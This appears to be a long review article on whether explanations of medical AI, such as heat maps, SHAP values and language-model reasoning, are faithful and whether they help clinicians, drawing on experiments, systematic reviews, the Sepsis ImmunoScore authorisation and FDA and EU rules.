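Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, did better, averaging 38%. It divides the X-ray into 11 named regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It then blacks out each region or a sensible combination, and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. If no removal reduces it by more than a quarter, MedFocus reports the whole image. A doctor may also find a label such as "heart" easier to interpret than a heat map.

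The advantage was largest on a dataset that supplied the 11 regions, where MedFocus scored 54%. On the Vietnamese X-rays, whose boxes are much smaller, it scored 15%, compared with 14% for ordinary occlusion. MedFocus can identify the lung that mattered but is less suited to finding a nodule inside it.

### Training models to use the image

Some kinds of training make models more likely to ignore the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, the original MedGemma gave the same answer without the image on 55% of 98 balanced questions. Fine-tuning five layers for consistency raised this to 65%, and fine-tuning all layers raised it to 81%. Ignoring the X-ray is an easy way to answer consistently. Training for accuracy has a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a finding that training on medical questions without images can raise scores on image benchmarks as much as, or more than, training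 with images.

Developers can instead penalise a model for ignoring the image. CORAL, a training method in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), pairs each image with a similar-looking one that has a different label and discourages the model from treating the two alike. General medical training may help too. Xiong and colleagues found that Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed their filter on 4.9% of questions, about twice the original model's share.

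Gong and colleagues trained the map directly by rewarding their model both for correct answers and for the share of its map that lay inside a box people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. This share rose from 19% to 30%, compared with 25% for a model with similar training but no map reward. Adding the map reward to the same training also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points.

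The images were photographs, charts and documents, not medical scans, and the models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters. The training rewarded overlap with the box, so the higher overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness. A model could learn to direct its attention into the box while still basing its answer on the wording of the question. Gong and colleagues ran their deletion tests on a model without this training. Testing a model with the boxed region covered, both before and after training, would show whether its answers had become more dependent on that region or only the map had changed.

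## Experiments with clinicians

Tests on data can measure how well an explanation fits a model, but not whether a doctor who sees the explanation makes better decisions.

### What an experiment has to compare

An experiment on explanations needs at least three conditions: the clinician alone, the clinician with the model's prediction, and the clinician with both the prediction and its explanation. The study of low blood oxygen during surgery lacked the second condition.

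Accuracy also has to be broken down by whether the model's advice was right. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and it can increase while overall accuracy improves. For a yes-or-no diagnosis:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of cases in which the model is right, f is how often clinicians follow it in those cases, and r is how often they reject it when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 85% of cases, and clinicians follow 90% of its correct advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 82.5%. If an explanation makes all the advice more persuasive, so that they follow 98% of the correct advice but reject only 20% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 86.3%, although they catch half as many of the model's errors.

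If the model is more accurate than the doctors, an explanation can therefore raise their average accuracy just by convincing them to follow the model's advice. To test whether the explanation helps doctors reject bad advice, a study needs enough cases in which the advice is bad.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built such cases on purpose in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. In 13 American states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes, or short descriptions, of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)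 were causes.

The clinicians first judged two vignettes without AI, as a baseline. In the next six, a model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. The researchers randomised 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see them with explanations. The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps drawn over the X-ray, and they appeared only if a score was above 50.

In three of the six vignettes, all the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, one score came from a biased model. The trial's registry entry, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three kinds of bias, of which each clinician met one:

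| Diagnosis with the biased score | When the model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or higher |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

The clinicians did not know which vignettes had a biased score. The table shows how often their judgements were correct, with changes from the baseline in percentage points.

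| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points with scores alone and by 4.4 points with heat maps added. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps recovered 2.3 of them, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is consistent with the maps doing slight harm or reversing almost two thirds of the loss in accuracy.

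The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may understate how much a biased score misled people, because accuracy covers all three diagnoses and only one of them had a biased score. If the whole drop came from that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

Unfaithful maps do not obviously explain this result. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the map for one patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained the model to predict age but told the clinicians that it predicted pneumonia. Its map highlighted bones outside the lungs, since bone density changes with age. A radiologist would find that an absurd reason to diagnose pneumonia. The map therefore exposed the fault, as a heat map ideally should, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

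Part of the reason may be that clinicians did not know what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Training might help, but the trial did not test it. A clinician who notices the highlighted bones still has to make the diagnosis, perhaps with a high pneumonia score in mind.

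Whether a model like this would help a hospital overall depends on what share of patients get a biased score. By the trial's estimates, scores with heat maps raise average accuracy if fewer than about 33% of patients get a biased score, because 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 0.33. For scores alone, the limit is about 20%. The difference between these limits is uncertain because it depends on the small effects of the maps. Even if average accuracy rises, one group, such as patients over 80, could be seriously harmed.

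Software could withhold inaccurate predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who chose treatments for acute respiratory failure. They were right 62% of the time on their own, 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and 55% when the software withheld those predictions. But withholding them increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something that is there. Real software would also withhold some accurate predictions and show some inaccurate ones, because it can't identify inaccurate predictions with certainty.

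### Brain tumours and mammograms

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons each graded gliomas on 25 MRI scans. Seeing the model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, close to the model's own 88.0%. Adding a heat map raised it by only another 0.8 points, to 88.5%.

Of the answers that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse. With only two grades to choose from, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so 100 changes would produce 69 corrections and 31 new errors, a net gain of 38. The total gain was 0.8 points on 875 readings, or seven answers, which implies about 18 changes. The maps therefore seldom changed an answer, and the 31% is based on very few cases.

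A better saliency map might have had more influence. In a preprint, Jin and Fatehi explain that they chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did well in computer tests of truthfulness. But it scored only 0.03 out of 1 in the earlier test on artificial tumours.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, avoided the question of map quality by making the explanations by hand. They had 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whether they had no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. Attempts to shift their attitude to AI beforehand made little difference. Because the explanations were handmade, faulty attribution software can't be the only reason radiologists follow wrong suggestions, but the study doesn't show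 how they would react to the blurred or scattered maps that real software often produces.

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing levels of explanation for a breast cancer model, and neither trust nor diagnosis consistently improved. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit for radiologists who classified 200 suspicious mammogram findings as benign or malignant. It had only four readers, all from one institute, with 2.5 to 20 years of experience, so it is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

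### Explanations that name clinical features

A red patch on a heat map of a mole may cover an irregular border, a change of colour and a ruler mark, so the dermatologist has to guess which of them led to the prediction.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network to diagnose melanoma from features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with these features, and the network learned to detect them. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two features typical of melanoma. Its explanation lists the features in words and outlines where each one appears. Because the model uses these features to make its diagnosis, it is closer to an interpretable model than to a heat map added afterwards.

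In one study, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles). Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's predictions, and 73.2% when the AI also explained its predictions by naming features of the lesion. The gain from adding explanations was not significant (p = 0.34). When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase was not significant either, but the results give no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

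A second study had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the AI's predictions and later with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, this is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

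The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from the first study. The newer software showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, while the older version showed them all. The newer classifier was also more accurate (86.5% against 81%), and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. They did not test these reasons separately.

The difference could also be due to chance. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −1 to 3 points for the first study and 0.6 to 5 for the second, so a true gain of about two points would fit both.

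The main weakness of the second study is that every dermatologist saw the same images twice, always with the explanations the second time. A second look at a difficult mole may improve the diagnosis even without an explanation. The researchers argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but their evidence comes from radiology. A control group that saw predictions without explanations both times would have shown whether a second look alone improves diagnosis.

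The study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. When explanations were shown, the number of points they paused on rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. They may have been checking the explanation against the mole, or they may just have had more to read on the screen. On images where the AI's prediction was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference with and without explanations.

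### Deliberately faulty explanations

In the *JAMA* trial, the model was flawed and the map showed the flaw. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the reverse, pairing a model's ordinary advice with a nonsensical explanation. The model is a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation normally lists the ten most influential items, using a version of Shapley values that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

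Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients under three conditions, at least a week apart. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses.

| | Alone | With recommended dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians made significantly smaller errors when they had both the dose and the explanation than when they worked alone. Their errors with both were not significantly different from their errors with the dose alone, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. Most of the improvement was among the four junior clinicians.

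For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, attaching each score to the wrong item without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so some of the decline may reflect clinicians who chose a good dose but felt less sure of it, which would be a reasonable response to an explanation that made no sense.

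The clinicians evidently read these explanations and responded to their content, whereas the absurd heat maps in the *JAMA* trial had little measurable effect. One possible reason is that a doctor can check an item such as yesterday's glucose against the patient's chart, but must first interpret a coloured patch on an X-ray. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish whether this is the reason.

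The intact explanations also have a problem, because the researchers had adjusted them to agree with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. Doctors would expect it to raise the dose, so the researchers added a constraint that reversed the sign. With all the constraints applied, the overlap between the explanations' top ten items and those the specialists considered most influential rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

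The constraints changed the explanation but not the network. If the original score came from an error in the explanation method, the constraints may have corrected it. But if the network did lower the dose in that situation, the constraints made a dangerous fault look reasonable, and a clinician would be less likely to notice it.

### Explanations written by a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of written explanation. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, already an old model, as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument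 for one diagnosis.

The last column of the table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong. Ranges appear where this rate depended on whether the explanation was also wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
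| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over no AI. It also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040), which is more than heat maps achieved in any of the experiments above. But the radiologists in this group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with a plain answer.

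The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still performed better. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with plain answers, 95.8% with lists and 94.0% with step-by-step arguments, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. This restriction also removes many cases in which the format could have made a difference.

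Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which may have made readers think that one of the five had to be right. Radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the plain answer, though they followed more of the right ones (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90%). The comparison between these two formats is rough, because each format had its own set of wrong cases, and there were only four or five for these two.

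GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so any format that persuaded them to follow it more often would probably have made them more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that such arguments can be unfaithful.

### Useful in a rating, but more accurate?

Radiologists in the three GPT-4 groups rated the help they received about equally, although the gain in accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 12.2 points. The format that worked best could not have been identified from the ratings alone.

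In the first melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 17.5%, but accuracy hardly changed. Trust seems to have depended more on whether clinicians agreed with the AI than on how reliable it was. On a scale of ten, trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. When the software gave explanations, it also showed how certain it was, but trust was almost the same whether that certainty was high (6.95) or low (6.96).

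In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans before and after seeing an AI's findings. The type of AI output they received did not significantly affect their assessments. They changed their own nodule findings in only 27 of 140 assessments, but their confidence in those findings changed in 82 and rose in 75 of those 82.

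Greater confidence helps if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, a confident doctor is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. A doctor's rating can't distinguish these cases, because the doctor gives it without knowing whether the advice was correct.

People can rate an explanation highly even when no model produced it. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about five displays for software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The researchers had drawn the coloured maps in an image editor and invented the numbers. The surgeons still gave the certainty map an average of 4.32 out of 5 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction was, which a map coloured by the researchers could not show.

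The survey was meant to find out which kinds of display surgeons would like, and drawings are enough for that. Saliency maps had the lowest average score of the five, 3.62, compared with 4.18 for certainty maps. Surgeons apparently care more about how certain the software's output is than about which parts of the image influenced it. The survey did not test whether either display would help them avoid an error in the operating theatre.

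In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI, and every type of explanation made them more willing to adopt it. They also considered the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its recommendations, but the study did not measure whether they challenged the right ones. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found more widely that studies link attribution methods more clearly to better perceptions than to better decisions.

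Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, some of the clinicians' self-reports, such as their familiarity with AI, varied with gender, age and experience, but their measured performance did not.

### What vignettes and reader studies cannot show

In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored images, and in a vignette study they judge written cases. Both let researchers give many people the same cases with known answers, and test wrong advice that would be unethical to give about a real patient. But participants have much less to work with than a doctor on a ward, who can examine the patient again, order a scan or wait an hour to see whether a drug helps. Any of these might expose a wrong prediction even without an explanation, so vignettes may exaggerate the harm of bad advice.

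The experiments may also understate it. Participants know that someone is assessing their answers, and they may examine a heat map they would skip during a busy night shift. They usually take part only once, so researchers can't see whether clinicians learn a model's weak points over several months or stop checking it because it is usually right.

The mix of cases is artificial too. Half of the AI-assisted vignettes in the *JAMA* trial contained a biased score. If errors are much rarer in practice, doctors may be less alert to them. In the second melanoma study, half of the moles were melanomas, and all the moles had looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Most moles that dermatologists see are clearly benign. An explanation that helps with difficult lesions might lead to unnecessary biopsies of harmless ones.

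Some experiments combine several kinds of information in one display. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) gave intensive-care clinicians advice on treating sepsis for four patients. One of its visual explanations showed the AI's predicted values together with what other clinicians had done in similar cases. The researchers tested the two as a single condition to save the participants time, so a clinician who accepted the advice could have been persuaded by the model's prediction or by the example of colleagues.

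A correct answer in a study also doesn't necessarily benefit a patient. The insulin study measured how close clinicians came to the specialists' doses, but not whether anyone's blood sugar improved. Average accuracy counts every error equally, even though a dose that differs from the specialists' by one unit may do no harm and a missed melanoma can be fatal.

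## What reviews and hospital use show

Most research on explanations of medical AI does not include an experiment with clinicians. In 2022, Jin and colleagues reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. In 35% of them, researchers tested the explanations only with computational measures. In 8%, doctors judged whether the explanations looked plausible, and 5% combined both kinds of test. More than half of the papers included neither.

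*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026) reports a newer and even lower count, in which 17 of 387 studies, or about 4%, did more than present their explanations. The two counts cover different kinds of images and may define evaluation differently, so the lower figure does not show that the field has got worse.

### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

For their systematic review of May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues looked for every study in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and screened 5,687 papers. They rejected 90 of the papers they read in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They kept 51 studies, 37 of which tested attribution, mostly as heat maps.

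The studies were small, with a median of ten participants. To judge their quality, the reviewers first checked each study against five criteria suited to its design. Meeting four or five criteria meant a low risk of bias, three a moderate risk, and fewer a high risk. They then adjusted the rating for size. A study with fewer than ten clinicians was high-risk however well its researchers had designed it, and one with 10 to 19 could be no better than moderate. Under this rule, 31 studies were high-risk, 13 moderate and eight low-risk. (These add up to 52, so the review seems to have counted one study twice.)

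Ud Din and colleagues call the size limits "somewhat arbitrary". A small sample makes a result less precise but doesn't necessarily bias it. A low risk of bias also doesn't mean that a study measured anything important. One of the eight low-risk studies was a survey of 97 clinicians, who found Grad-CAM maps understandable and trustworthy but did not use them to make a diagnosis.

The next table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly.

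| Outcome | Studies | Positive result | Mixed, no effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The 23 positive studies in the row for diagnostic decisions aren't all evidence that explanations help. Some compare doctors who had no AI with doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation. The review counts the glioma experiment as positive, for example, although almost all of the surgeons' improvement came from the prediction alone.

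Ratings of understanding are doubtful too. In another low-risk study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood six kinds of AI output.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. In one of them, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time. The review gives this figure once for deliberately wrong predictions and once for predictions in general. That rate would be alarming for wrong predictions but might be sensible for all predictions if the model was usually right.

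### Explanations that use examples or concepts

An example-based explanation shows the doctor similar past cases, or an altered version of the image that would have changed the model's answer. A concept-based explanation names clinical features, as the melanoma software did. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that both are more promising than heat maps, but the evidence comes from 11 example-based and six concept-based studies, most of them small.

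The largest study of example-based explanations randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images, LIME maps or maps from another attribution method. Those who saw the altered images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and these measures do not show whether anyone made better diagnoses.

Two smaller studies did measure diagnosis. Among 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. Ten others became more accurate when the software presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers suggest that comparing cases makes doctors think instead of just looking at a coloured region. This is plausible, but examples don't always help. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus. Their average error was 15.7 days when they saw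 the model's prediction and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation based on typical examples, but the difference was not significant.

The best comparison of concept-based explanations with attribution maps comes from prostate MRI. In one study, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists responded well to an interactive explanation that used concepts, and it improved their scoring of lesions. The studies also differed in design, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results was due to the concepts.

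### Four studies in hospitals

Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. The review gives most weight to a study from two emergency departments in California. It describes the study as evidence that 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but the original paper does not support this description.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia at each pixel of a chest X-ray. The software colours the X-ray according to these probabilities. The coloured map is therefore the network's output, not an explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map, of how the network produced it.

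The researchers also did not compare the physicians' diagnoses with and without the map. Instead, they asked physicians on duty three short questions about particular X-rays, and collected 202 responses. In 41 of these, or 20%, the physician reported that the map had contributed to a decision. Physicians could name several kinds of decision:

| Decision to which the map contributed | Responses |
|---|---|
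| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Tests | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several physicians reported ordering a COVID-19 test because of the map, and some of those tests were positive. A reader study that asked only for a diagnosis would miss this benefit. But the survey covered 11% of the X-rays the network analysed, and physicians could decline to answer, so the 20% may not be typical. Without a comparison group, the survey also can't show whether the map led to better decisions. The study is useful evidence about how doctors used a coloured map in the first months of the pandemic, but it doesn't show that explanations fail in practice.

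The second study, from three centres, tested software that grades the narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck from ultrasound videos. Ud Din and colleagues report that diagnosis improved significantly, but they do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the software's grades, and they did not rate the study as low-risk. The contrast they draw between this success and the failure in California is weak for these reasons and because the California study measured neither diagnostic accuracy nor the effect of an explanation.

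The third, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tests a model that checks whether an ultrasound image shows the right view of the fetus for taking measurements. The model explains its assessment by naming the anatomical landmarks it has found and suggesting how to improve the image. On 100 new videos, its explanations agreed with those of expert clinicians in 74.2% of cases, and a panel of clinicians found them useful in 75.0%. The person holding the probe can act on such advice at once and see whether the image improves, which is not possible with a heat map of a finished scan. However, the figures measure agreement and opinion, not whether the advice led to better scans.

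The fourth tested a system that models radiologists' intentions, and the review does not discuss its results in detail. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

### A sepsis score with SHAP values

Some explanations have reached hospitals as part of commercial products. In April 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. The tool was the first AI tool for sepsis that the agency authorised, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals were already using others that the FDA had not reviewed.

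According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the product uses a random forest of 1,000 trees to combine up to 22 inputs, including vital signs and blood tests, into a score from 0 to 100. The software then calculates SHAP values and sorts the inputs into two lists, those that increase the patient's risk and those that decrease it.

The summary includes an example screen for a patient with a score of 92. The first list includes a breathing rate of 63 per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of 39.9 °C. The second contains a white-cell count of 11.5, which appears to have the same mark as other abnormal values on the screen. A doctor who associates a raised white-cell count with infection may wonder why it counts against sepsis.

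A likely reason is that the SHAP values start from a reference, the average score of the 2,366 patients in the training data. All of these patients had had a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. A white-cell count slightly above normal may be low for such patients, so it could lower the score relative to theirs, although it might raise it relative to a healthy person's. The example screen does not show the reference, but it links to information on how to interpret the output.

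The heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" can also be read as a claim about causes. A drug that brings down a fever might lower the score without treating the infection. The FDA states that the product is not intended to monitor a patient's response to treatment, but a doctor would have to learn this from the labelling.

The product handles missing tests better than the models in Kamalov's study of dementia. It can fill in ten of the 22 inputs if they are missing, and the example screen lists the missing albumin test separately as unavailable, so the doctor can see that nobody measured it. The filled-in value still affects the score, and the screen does not show by how much.

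The filing includes a test of how reproducible the SHAP values are. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Innolitics reports that the ten most important inputs all scored above 0.90 and the rest above 0.75, except temperature, which scored above 0.5. This is more testing than most published explanations receive, but a method that makes the same mistake every time would also score well. The test does not show whether the values are faithful to the model or help doctors.

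The evidence for the score itself is stronger. In 746 patients from three hospitals, it had an AUC of 0.81 when the researchers defined sepsis by the majority verdict of three physicians. But Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, describe better decisions and patient outcomes only as potential benefits. Roche, which markets the product, advertises that explaining the results "can build trust". The experiments with clinicians make this claim believable, but they also show that trust can rise without accuracy improving.

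### What American and European rules ask for

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that only 18.8% of studies included any form of explanation, and warns that regulators "now expect such interpretability". Regulators' official texts call for clinicians to be able to interpret a system's output, but do not require SHAP values or heat maps.

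In its order authorising Sepsis ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) names over-reliance and misinterpretation as risks to patients. To reduce these risks, it requires clear labelling, the information doctors need to interpret the score, and a study showing that intended users can use the product safely and interpret its results correctly. These requirements also apply to later products of the same type. A manufacturer could meet them without showing any attribution scores.

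This approach fits the evidence better than requiring the product to display an explanation, because it tests what users do with the product. But the order does not require the study to include patients for whom the score is wrong. The manufacturer must also monitor the score's performance after the product goes on sale, but the order does not mention monitoring whether doctors follow wrong scores.

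Explanation plays a larger part in deciding which software the FDA regulates at all. Under American law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
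- It lets them review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so adding even a good heat map can't exempt it from regulation. For software that uses only information from the patient's record, exemption can depend on the fourth criterion. A SHAP chart would be weak support for a claim to meet that criterion, because a doctor can check that the breathing rate really was 63 but can't tell from the chart whether the model was right to give it so much weight. According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should provide, among other things, relevant information about the patient and anything else known or unknown that the doctor should consider, but a SHAP chart doesn't show what the model is missing.

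The FDA also says that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, because a doctor may not have time for it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical. A warning that a patient may develop sepsis within 24 hours might or might not count. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are part of the law.

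The EU AI Act's transparency requirement will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither requirement prescribes a method of explanation, so developers will have to choose one and show that it works.

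Many developers may choose heat maps or SHAP because the software is free and familiar. Ud Din and colleagues call the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer "empirically unsupported". A heat map could help a developer meet a transparency requirement. But if doctors find the map convincing when the model is wrong, it could also make the requirement on over-reliance harder to meet.

### Testing explanations on the ward

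By observing hospital use, researchers can learn things that a single session on a screen can't show, such as how often doctors open an explanation, what they do next, and whether they still look at explanations after six months. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they get better at judging when a model is wrong, tire of its explanations, or lose some of their own skill.

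But observation alone can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction shown with it. It also captures only the model errors that happen to occur, whereas an experiment can include as many as the researchers need. To see how much the number of errors matters, suppose doctors follow 90% of a model's correct advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice, and an explanation raises the second figure to 50%.

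| | Share of advice that is wrong | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 10% | 85% | 86% | About 19,500 |
| Experiment | 50% | 65% | 70% | About 1,400 |

The last column gives the number of decisions researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The explanation has the same effect on doctors in both rows, but it has far fewer opportunities to help on the ward.

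A randomised trial in hospitals could combine the advantages of both approaches. For example, every doctor would see the sepsis score, but only half would see the lists of parameters that increase or decrease the risk. Researchers could then compare how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics, how many patients without it got them unnecessarily, and how many patients died. Randomising doctors would be better than randomising patients, because a doctor who learned from the lists how the score behaves would also use that knowledge on patients whose lists were hidden. However, the trial would then need more patients, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, so it would probably have to involve many hospitals.
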